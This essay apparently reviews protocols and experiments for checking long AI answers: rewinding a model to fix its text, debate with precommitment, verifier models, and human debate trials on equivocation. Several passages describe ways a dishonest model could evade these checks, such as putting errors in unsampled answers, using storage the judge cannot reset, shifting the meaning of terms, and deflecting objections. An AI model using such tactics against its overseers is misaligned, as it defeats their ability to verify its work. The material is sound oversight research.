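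Chen and colleagues had already combined sampling with a hash tree. In their protocol, Alice commits to her record with a digest, proves that the record leads to her conclusion and opens 2/ε random answers, or seven when ε is 0.3. A single run accepts a false claim at most half the time, provided Alice cannot find hash collisions. To prove that Alice must have a complete record, they imagine rewinding her to the point just after she sends the digest. In Guan and colleagues' protocol, the judge actually rewinds her, which removes the need for the digest.

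The judge's choices also have to be unpredictable, since a model that could predict which answers the judge would check could put all its errors in the others. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) reports a further limit on checks that anyone can repeat without random choices, which applies even to robust computations.

### An honest model that is sometimes wrong

The published protocol rejects Alice if a single sampled answer is wrong. Suppose she honestly predicts the expert's answers and is right 99 per cent of the time. A robust procedure tolerates far more errors than that, so her conclusion is safe, but she passes all 80 checks only 45 per cent of the time.

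The judge could allow a few mismatches. With ε = 0.3, a judge who makes 160 checks and accepts up to eight mismatches still accepts a false claim with probability below 2⁻⁴¹, and an honest Alice passes more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Guan and colleagues do not include this allowance, but it is compatible with their robustness assumption.

Doubly-efficient debate has the same difficulty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and leave open what happens when the predictions are only approximately right. That case would be harder for them because their main protocol covers arguments in which one wrong step can reverse the result.

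### Two measurements of cost

Guan and colleagues built the protocol and tested it on handwritten digits. They used a classifier of the same design as the judge in the 2018 digit debate in place of the human expert. The classifier predicts a digit from six visible pixels and is right for 59.4 per cent of random six-pixel views. The computation takes many random views of one image, checks whether the classifier predicts a given digit from each, and outputs "yes" if it does for more than half of them.

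If 206 of the 256 views in such a vote give the digit 5, changing 78 of those answers would leave 128, which is no longer a majority. The output survives any 77 changes, so its robustness, ε, is 77/256, or about 0.30.

| Views of the image | Answers the judge checks | Time to compute the vote directly | Judge's time, as a multiple | Prover's time, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
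| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 | 117 |
| about 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 | 61 |
| about 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 59 |

The figures are medians over about 50 images. At every size the judge checks between 74 and 80 answers, which fits the sampling bound for ε between 0.30 and 0.32. At the largest size, 2²⁶ views, the judge takes 0.12 times as long as computing the vote directly would, and the prover takes about 60 times as long. Below about seven million views, the judge would finish sooner by computing the vote directly.

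These times understate the benefit when judgements are slow to make, because Guan and colleagues computed the classifier's answers in advance and both methods only had to look them up in a table. If each answer took a person one minute, 80 answers would take 80 minutes and 67 million would take nearly 128 years.

The choice of images helped keep the number of checks low. Guan and colleagues took the first 50 test images that had a robustness of at least 1/8 with 256 views. The median robustness of about 0.3 means roughly four fifths of the views favoured the right digit. If only 59.4 per cent of an image's views were right, its robustness would be about 0.09 and the judge would need about 290 checks.

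Their other experiment compares rewinding with hashing. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) presents a fast hash-based system for proving that large batches of simple computations are correct. Guan and colleagues, who include one of Flock's designers, kept its underlying proof and replaced the hash tree with rewinding. The prover then ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest batch, with a record of about 17 billion bits, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8.

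This speedup has three causes, which the experiment does not measure separately. The prover no longer hashes anything, it leaves part of the encoding unfinished until the judge asks for a particular row, and it works to a lower security target over a smaller number system. Unlike Flock's prover, a rewound model cannot retry in private. It gets one attempt per run and the judge sees the result, so Guan and colleagues consider an error rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ sufficient. If a developer checks a million false answers at that rate, the chance that any passes is about one in a million.

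Another advantage of Flock is that its proofs convince people who have never had access to the prover's machine, whereas rewinding convinces only those who control that machine or trust whoever does. With rewinding, a regulator who doubts a company's account of what its model said would have to run the model, or have the company run it on hardware they both trust.

### What the restore has to reset

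The argument about a fixed text fails if Alice's reply can depend on anything that the judge does not restore, even a counter. Suppose Alice can write to a file that keeps its contents when the judge restores her state, and she uses it to count requests. In the colouring game, she says red to the first request and blue to the second, so she passes on every pair without knowing which other point the judge asked about.

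Guan and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold for a model with outside storage that the judge cannot rewind. Files, databases, editable web pages and messages to other agents all count as storage. Developers cannot assume that isolation works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board.

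The sources that Alice consults can store information too. In the formal model, a source's answer never depends on earlier questions. A live website with a comment box breaks this rule, as does an expert who remembers what Alice asked ten minutes ago. A developer could give her a frozen copy of the website and keep her from contacting the expert directly. The developer would also have to finish questioning her about one answer before training her further, because training changes the model that the saved state belongs to.

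The saved state must also include the random numbers the model will use next. Suppose Alice knows two valid colourings of a map, identical except that red and blue are swapped, and picks one at random whenever the judge asks for a colour. She may use one colouring for France and the other for Spain, give both countries the same colour, and lose although her claim is true. If the judge also restores the random numbers, she picks the same colouring each time. The proof against a dishonest model also requires restoring them, because it treats a model that uses randomness as a random choice among fixed texts.

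Language models normally generate words partly at random, so the developer would have to save the state of the random number generator. The developer would also have to remove slight variations in a large model's arithmetic, which can arise from the way a server groups its requests and can change a word.

### From majority votes to written answers

Guan and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept. In both, the prover was an ordinary program that followed the protocol, so the measurements show the resources used and not how an AI model would behave. Guan and colleagues also assume that saving and restoring add no overhead, but a real model would have to copy its state before every question.

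They also acknowledge that the digit task does not need their protocol. A judge who can check 80 random views can estimate the majority from those views without involving a model. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does more than count the answers, or when earlier answers determine later questions. Their circuits did neither, and nobody has yet shown that a realistic oversight task is robust enough, which Chen and colleagues list as an open question.

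To check a 100-page summary of quantitative easing this way, the judge would first need a written procedure for producing its conclusion. The procedure might be to list every relevant study, ask an expert a fixed set of questions about each one, and combine the answers by a stated rule. An ordinary summary isn't produced by such a procedure. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check tasks that nobody knows how to describe step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the related problem that a very capable system might reach its answer by a computation with no record short enough for people to verify.

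The procedure would also have to be robust. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against raters' accidental errors but does little against a model that chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose a conclusion depends on all 100 steps of an argument being sound, and one step is not. A dishonest Alice has to falsify one answer in 100 if each step has one rater, but at most eight in 1,500, a smaller fraction, if each step has 15. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching her, the judge needs 95 checks with one rater per step and about 470 with 15. Independent lines of evidence would help more, because Alice would have to falsify answers in several of them to change the conclusion.

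Prose adds a difficulty because its pages have to agree with one another. If Alice has not written her summary when the judge saves her state, her replies still define a fixed text, but she produces page 60 without having written page 17. She could then contradict herself by accident, even if she is honest. She can avoid this by writing the whole summary first, but then the developer can store it instead of rewinding her.

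Random checks will usually miss a contradiction between two pages, but an opponent could generate every page from the saved state, read them and name the two that conflict. The judge would then restore the same state and request those two pages separately. Rewinding the model this way keeps the wording of its answer unchanged for the debate.

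## Experiments with AI debaters

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested the effect of commitment by running the same debate about handwritten digits with and without a rule that the lying debater must name its false answer in advance. Later experiments have used language models and much longer answers, but none appears to have made this comparison.

### A named lie and an unnamed one

Two debaters see an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, sees only the pixels they reveal, one per turn, four or six in total. The debaters cannot fake a pixel, but each can choose whichever one helps its case. Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and left it unchanged. They made one debater argue for the true digit and the other lie.

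With precommitment, the liar names one wrong digit before the first pixel is revealed and keeps to it. The judge scores all ten digits, and the debater whose digit has the higher score wins. Without precommitment, the liar wins if any of the nine wrong digits gets the judge's top score.

A tree search, not a trained model, chooses each debater's moves. It runs 10,000 rollouts per move, which are simulated continuations of the game that the judge scores. The search therefore has access to this judge's exact output for any set of pixels, and the debaters play close to the best possible game.

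Irving and colleagues searched for the best lie for each image by playing nine games, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. Because the search is partly random, playing nine games also increased the liar's chance of winning by luck. They reduced this effect by playing three games for each lie and averaging the results, which raised the honest debater's win rate by just over one percentage point.

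| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment | Liar wins, no precommitment | Liar wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% | 40.3% | 14.8% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% | 25.6% | 11.1% |

Naming the lie cuts the liar's success rate by nearly two thirds with four pixels and by more than half with six. If the debaters revealed the same pixels under both rules, the results would be identical, because the true digit beats each of the nine lies exactly when it has the highest score of all ten. The difference therefore comes from how the debaters choose pixels once the lie is known. If the image is a 4 and the liar has named 9, the honest debater can pick pixels where a 4 has ink and a 9 usually does not. Those pixels may do little to rule out a 6, and a liar who hasn't named a digit can steer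 the judge towards 6 instead.

Precommitment also makes the order of play matter less. In four-pixel games where the dishonest debater doesn't have to commit to a false answer beforehand, the honest debater wins 51.0 per cent of games when it moves first and 68.4 per cent when it moves second. When the dishonest debater does have to commit, the honest debater wins 83.8 per cent moving first and 86.7 per cent moving second. Kovařík and Carey treat a large effect of speaking order as a warning sign, so by their test the debate with precommitment is more trustworthy.

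These figures do not carry over to a 100-page answer. The liar in this experiment committed to only one of ten labels and could not fake the pixels. The author of a long report could also invent evidence if not committed to a text, so requiring that commitment might make a larger difference. On the other hand, the honest debater knew the truth and could check the judge's scores before every move, while an opponent reading a long report may overlook the error.

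Most of the lies that still succeeded involved an 8 or a 9. Debaters could easily persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8, for example, and Irving and colleagues suggest this is because they could reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest debater could not show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have a stroke. An opponent who can only quote passages from a report has the same difficulty showing what it omits. The proposal that an author must point to the supporting sentences when challenged would help, because an author who couldn't find any would reveal the gap.

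### Why debates over assigned answers cannot test the rule

To test the rule for long answers, an experimenter would have to run the same debates under two conditions. In the first, the debater hands over the whole document before the opponent chooses a passage. In the second, the debater writes the contested passage after hearing the objection. The judge would read only the opened passages in both, and the experimenter would count how often the judge accepted a false conclusion. Rewinding the model, as Guan and colleagues do, could also create the first condition.

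Most studies with language models meet only the first condition, and the fixed answer is short. The experimenters assign each debater one of two answers to a multiple-choice question, and the debater defends it to the end. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not read. Human judges were 88 per cent accurate with debate, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 60 per cent without help. For model judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 per cent. These comparisons measure the value of having debaters, or of having two advisers instead of one. None of the debaters could change its answer or write the passage it quoted from.

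*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extends the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters randomly assigned the consultant the right or the wrong answer to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews this line of work and limits its findings to cases where the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time. Debate's advantage therefore depends partly on how often the experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives two debaters opposing positions on claims about COVID-19. After debate, model judges with human-like profiles were right 78.5 per cent of the time, and human judges 70.1 per cent.

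Letting a debater choose its own side is not enough to test the rule either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), the debater picks one of two stances and must state it "without altering it" before the argument begins. Debaters were much more likely to choose against their original stance if the judge had a persona opposed to it. The commitment kept them from adapting their position to the opponent, but it came too late to keep them from adapting it to the judge. Someone writing a long report could likewise write every page to suit the reader's known opinions, and a commitment would then keep those pages as written.

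### Debaters who may change their answers

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a debate in which models had to keep their answers with a discussion in which they could change them. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate, each model defended its first answer for up to five turns. In the discussion, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's.

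Two weak judge models averaged 49.2 per cent accuracy with debate and 62.1 per cent when the models could switch. Switching did better in 10 of 12 conditions, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in eight of those. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better. Judges that only read separate arguments from both models were right 57.0 per cent of the time.

These results may not count against holding debaters to their answers, because Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest model would threaten both methods. The models also switch openly, and only to the answer their partner already holds. They cannot switch to a third answer, as Alice does when she abandons Alaska for Hawaii, or rewrite a page while claiming that their answer is unchanged.

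The judges also had little left to decide, because the models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases. One judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. With that judge, more than a third of discussions ended with both models agreeing on a wrong answer. Always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair would have given 64.6 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the 62.1 per cent the judges achieved.

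Models vary greatly in how often they change their answers when allowed to. While a disagreement lasted, GPT-4o changed its answer on 86 per cent of its turns and Kimi K2 Thinking on 35 per cent. By contrast, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that when committees of models discussed opinion questions, members' final answers rarely differed from their first ones. None of these models had learned to win debates by changing its answer, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what models would learn in training if the rules allowed switching.

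### Complete programs under criticism

Several recent experiments have used longer fixed answers. In work published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had models write complete programs or solve ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule that transforms one grid of coloured squares into another. The solutions stayed fixed while the models argued about them. The judge could read each solution in full and declare both right or both wrong.

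Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. The worst results came when both GPT-5-mini debaters had written faulty programs. The judge, GPT-5-nano, gave the correct verdict 11 per cent of the time after a debate and 62 per cent after hearing two consultants who did not interact. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw each debater answer the other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right. Making both debaters commit to their answers before challenges does not prevent this error, because a debater can still win by defending a bad answer against a worse one.

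In another test, each debater drafted four speeches and used the best, without changing the solution. On the puzzles, when only one solution was under discussion, the GPT-5 judge's accuracy rose from 72.6 to 80.1 per cent with debate but fell from 78.0 to 75.0 per cent with consultancy. More persuasive speeches therefore helped the judge in debates about a single puzzle solution, but the same change slightly favoured consultancy when the single solution was a program.

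In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a later paper by the same two researchers and a third, one model writes a complete program or grid for another to criticise, and neither may switch positions. The tests covered 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers.

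Removing every speech after the critic's first made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without those speeches in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A fixed answer and one criticism provided nearly all the benefit, so the author's replies added little in these debates. In one of the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when there was one. Failing to check would also defeat the rule for long answers, because an authentic page is of little use unless the judge examines it.

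Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied what happens when the author tries harder to win. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, about 52,500 texts in all. It then selected the solutions the judge rated highest. This imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model. It also follows the rule's required order, because each solution is written before its criticisms.

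Without a critic, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate on programming problems and machine-checkable proofs, even as the judge rated them more highly. Adding a critic reduced this problem. A round of replies further improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Choosing the most damaging criticisms instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The critics had no space to reason privately, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge was less likely to accept their objections. An opponent searching a 200-page document would likewise need time to read it before speaking.

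All three experiments gave the judge the whole solution. They show how criticism of a fixed answer can help or mislead a judge, but they do not test a judge who has to rely on a few opened passages.

### Proofs, critics and critics of critics

The closest example from large-scale training is a system for mathematical proofs, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes as "debate-like". In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write a complete proof and a second, the verifier, to list the proof's flaws and score it. The verifier gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. A proof also loses marks if it relies on a published result without proving it. The model writing the proof therefore cannot leave out a step and promise to supply it later, and the rule for long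 answers needs the same completeness.

At first, the verifier was rewarded for matching scores from human experts, so it could earn the full reward for giving a bad proof a low score even if the flaws it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a criticism based on invented flaws earned little or nothing. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and part of the reward, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, not from better criticism.

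Unlike a debater, the verifier is rewarded for agreeing with the expert's score, so it has no incentive to defeat the author. The author may write a new proof instead of answering the criticism in front of a judge, and the verifier then reads the whole new proof. This is the arrangement in which Alice may submit a corrected document, provided that all of it is open to a new challenge.

Generating more drafts also makes it more likely that a flawed proof will pass the checks. In the largest searches, the system could produce 512 new proofs a round for up to 16 rounds, and it stopped when one passed 64 separate checks. If every draft contained a flaw that each check independently had a 90 per cent chance of missing, about ten of the 8,192 possible drafts would pass all 64 checks, and the search would stop at the first. Human experts assessed the final proofs for the published results, which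 included full solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

Both checking models read the whole problem and proof, and the meta-verifier also reads the criticism, so the system does not test whether a judge can rely on excerpts. Shao and colleagues do report that confirming a flaw someone else has found is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it more efficiently, which supports one assumption behind the rule. A direct test could show the meta-verifier only the disputed step and the lines it depends on. The test could first take this text from a stored proof, then have an author write it after seeing the criticism.

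## Trials with human debaters: fixed words with shifting meanings

In the second half of 2019, a research team at OpenAI had people take the place of AI debaters. People who understood physics argued before judges who did not, and the team looked for ways a misleading debater could win. It found that a debater could change what a claim meant without changing its words.

### Honest and dishonest experts

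One expert defended the right answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and wrong answers. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the meltwater fills that volume.

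The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the first debates, experts took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers hired through Mechanical Turk judged the debates. The team then tried better judges, who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

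Dishonest debaters often won by deflecting. In one debate, the honest expert asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest expert pretended not to know what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered.

Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by choosing how to frame the problem. They broke it down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they spent the debate attacking this framing than when they presented their own argument.

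Barnes and colleagues therefore had both debaters submit their cases at the same time. Each case consisted of an answer and two to four supporting subclaims, in no more than 250 characters. Both debaters then raised objections, again simultaneously, and one disputed objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last round. Neither debater could now tailor an opening case to the other's, and both had to defend an answer of their own.

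A dishonest debater could still lead the debate towards a harmless side issue. Barnes and Christiano later made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. An honest debater who knows where the error is can accept this loss, because exposing the error wins the points back.

### Five primes up to 10

The new format made it easier to pin a debater to a particular claim, but debaters could still dispute what the claim meant. A summary posted under Barnes and colleagues' write-up illustrates this with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Alice says there are five, and supports this with two subclaims:

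- There are three primes between 0 and 5.
- There are two primes between 5 and 10.

If Bob challenges the first subclaim, Alice lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list is correct if "between" includes the endpoints, and a judge who sees only one of them has no reason to object. If Bob instead challenges the addition, Alice says that the two ranges do not overlap, so their counts add up to five.

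Her argument fails under every consistent reading of "between", but it fails in different places:

| Where 5 belongs | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ranges | 3 | 2 | The total counts 5 twice |
| First range only | 3 | 1 | The second subclaim |
| Second range only | 2 | 2 | The first subclaim |
| Neither range | 2 | 1 | Both subclaims |

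Bob has to choose one place to attack, and Alice then chooses a reading under which that place is sound.

A complete fixed answer stops this if it has to list the primes. Alice must then write down five entries before Bob says anything. If she lists 5 twice, Bob opens both entries to show the repeat. If she lists five different numbers, at least one is not prime. If she includes 9, for example, Bob can point out that it is 3 times 3. Every list she could commit to has a flaw that Bob can show, and the judge can see it without knowing what "between" means.

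If Alice commits only to the two subclaims, the commitment does not help Bob. She never changes their wording, so a hash of the text would match under all four readings. A debater can still equivocate on any term that the committed text leaves ambiguous.

### Definitions that need definitions

The obvious fix is to make Alice define her terms in advance. In the primes example, she can do this with one inequality. Defining terms is harder in an example from the physics debates, where a debater argued that a floating iceberg sinks lower once its air escapes, so it displaces more water and the water spills over.

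If Bob denies that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the displacement of the ice alone, which does increase because more of the ice is under water. If he denies that the water spills over, she says she meant the ice and the air together. A larger total displacement would raise the water level, but the total does not change.

For example, an iceberg of 90 kilograms displaces 90 litres of water. Suppose the submerged part is 70 litres of ice and a 20-litre air bubble. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, 90 litres of ice are under water. The ice displaces 20 litres more than before, but the total displacement is still 90 litres. If Alice had to commit to a table of these volumes, Bob could open the totals before and after and win, much as he could with the list of primes.

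But somebody has to know in advance which figures to ask for. Barnes and colleagues describe several more ambiguities in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". It may refer to the volume of ice under water or to the water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. "Weight" may mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force that remains after the air's buoyancy. The phrase may also cover displaced air as well as water. Whether the bubble counts is a fourth choice, and if the four choices are independent and have two options each, the phrase would have 16 readings.

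The words in a definition can themselves be ambiguous. If Alice defines displacement as "the volume of the iceberg below the waterline", Bob still has to ask whether the iceberg includes the bubble. Defining terms has no natural end, so an author stops when space or patience runs out, and an opponent can still find a term that the definitions do not settle.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes described trying to avoid this by having debaters write down every claim they might need and then argue only from that list. She found it intractable, because a debate can go in too many directions and an opponent will look for a question the list does not cover. Barnes and Christiano had similar trouble with the wording of the physics problems. They thought even a long explanation might leave some ambiguity, so they let debaters ask a "question-definer", a person who ruled on what the problem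 meant without seeing the debate.

A 100-page report has far more room for definitions and tables than a 250-character case. It also contains more passages that make sense under only one reading, so these trials probably exaggerate how easily a debater could equivocate about a long text. But Bob still has to show the judge enough of those passages to rule out the other readings, and the judge can read only a little.

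Barnes and colleagues also give a formal example in which a precise description would be too long for the judge to read. Alice misstates the result of a long computation and describes the memory contents at its midpoint in a short, vague text. Only one precise state follows from the start, and only one leads to her false result, so Bob can ask about a single bit on which those two differ and use her answer to choose which half to challenge. In later rounds, the descriptions at both ends of the disputed stretch are vague as well. Exponentially many states may then fit either side, and no short series of questions will show Bob which half is wrong.

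A hash of the exact midpoint solves this version of the problem because a computer's memory has exact contents. Hashing doesn't work for Alice's argument, since the meaning of "displacement" has no exact contents to hash.

### Asking an earlier copy what it meant

The team's remedy was cross-examination. The software saves a copy of Alice immediately after she makes a statement, and Bob may later ask that copy what she meant. The copy does not know which part of her argument he has challenged since then. This is a form of rewinding, and in theory it extends debate to NEXP.

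In Barnes and colleagues' own version of the prime example, the honest debater asks an earlier copy of the other debater to state "between 5 and 10" as inequalities. The copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim that there are two primes is false, and the honest debater attacks it. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would instead have attacked the step from the subclaims to the total.

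Bob can usually show a contradiction even if the copy answers at random, because the rules let him repeat a question about ten times and show the judge any of the replies. If the copy chose between two readings by tossing a coin, it would give the same reading all ten times in only one case out of 512. This questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the replies that a debater quotes.

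Cross-examination therefore has Alice define terms when asked, so she does not have to foresee every term that might cause trouble, but it does not let her adapt the definitions to the challenge. Combining it with a fixed answer would hold her to one meaning as well as one wording.

She may try to evade the question, for example by replying that it makes no sense to call the claim true or false. Barnes and colleagues think this should stop her from relying on the claim later, because Bob could then quote her reply. They admit that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

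Barnes and colleagues also expect trouble in training. Alice wants her copies to agree with one another but to be unpredictable to Bob, who is a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which partners must make the same move but cannot coordinate in secret. They think the game has no equilibrium, which would be a set of strategies that neither side wants to change, so the debaters' behaviour might never settle.

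Bob's advantage also depends on whether he can predict what Alice's copies will answer. A reader pointed out that two copies of a model may not know the same things, since each might spend its effort on its own side of the argument. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their trained weights, though it was uncertain whether anything like this would work.

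### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, if Alice answers a question about an earlier statement in a way that Bob did not expect, they return to the round in which she made the statement. She confirms what she meant, and they replay the debate from there. If a debate ends without any such return, both sides could predict the answers they needed, which has the same effect as fixing those answers in advance. This method depends on both sides acting in good faith, because a debater who expected to lose could keep going back forever.

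The other substitute uses teams of two. Each debater has a partner who leaves the room before the debate begins, and the debaters write notes about what they mean, which the judge does not see. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, he can challenge her answer:

1. Alice's partner returns, reads the debate and notes only as far as the disputed statement, and answers the same question.
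2. Bob's partner reads the whole debate so far and sees both answers without their authors' names.
3. Bob's partner guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

If Alice has adjusted her answer to suit the later debate, it will often differ recognisably from her partner's. If she explained herself clearly in her notes and kept to them, the two answers should look alike, and Bob's partner can only guess which one is Alice's.

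Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it. Barnes and Christiano later listed a simpler version, in which the partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the questions in the debater's place. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes, but Barnes and Christiano report no separate results for it.

Readers of the original write-up found several problems with challenges. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that thinks it has less than an even chance with the judge should make a challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. A challenge also leaks information. If Alice has given herself two possible meanings and now needs one of them, she can challenge Bob so that her own partner reads the whole debate and learns which one she needs. If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team can use it early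 so that the honest team can't.

One reader proposed to do without the challenger's partner. Bob would ask a yes-or-no question, Alice and her partner would answer separately, and Bob would win if they disagreed. Bob's partner would read nothing, so the challenge could not leak anything to his team. But the same reader noted that Bob could ask about something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of saying yes, they would disagree, and so lose the challenge, 32 per cent of the time.

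Another reader replied that this was why the original version had a person compare the answers. "Dog" and "canine" are different words, but the difference rarely matters, and a person can tell when it does. A referee on neither team could judge this without passing information to either. The same reader warned that partners could agree to always say yes. The reply was that Bob could word his question so that a yes helped his case.

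The objection about honest disagreement applies mainly to people, because a fully restored model always gives the same answer to the same question. Repeating the question would reveal no contradictions, but Alice could give only one answer anyway.

### How much the trials show

Barnes and colleagues do not report the number of debates, the number of judges or any win rates. They had planned to compare judges who read a debate with judges who had no help and judges who read a single explanation, but they dropped these comparisons to revise the rules faster. They do not claim to have reached the target of 90 per cent. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work.

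In the December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano chose judges more carefully. They accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be attentive but still find the debates difficult. They too describe problems and remedies without giving accuracy figures.

The trials are also a poor guide to how often equivocation succeeds, because the team looked for the easiest questions on which debate should have worked but did not. Team members also played many of the debates themselves, and in at least one, Barnes argued both sides.

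A single clear case is enough to show that a loophole exists. The iceberg argument is a clear case because anyone can check that it has two readings and that each part of the argument needs a different one. If people can find this tactic, a capable model trained to win debates could probably find it too.

The evidence that cross-examination closes the loophole is weaker. Barnes and colleagues say that it seems to help in practice and looks promising in several examples, but they do not compare debates with and without it. Human debaters also had to use substitutes for it. Even if nobody managed to cheat in a long run of debates, a model might still find a trick that people had missed. Barnes told Filan that she did not expect strong assurance from trials of this kind and hoped for arguments that a rule excludes whole classes of dishonest strategies.
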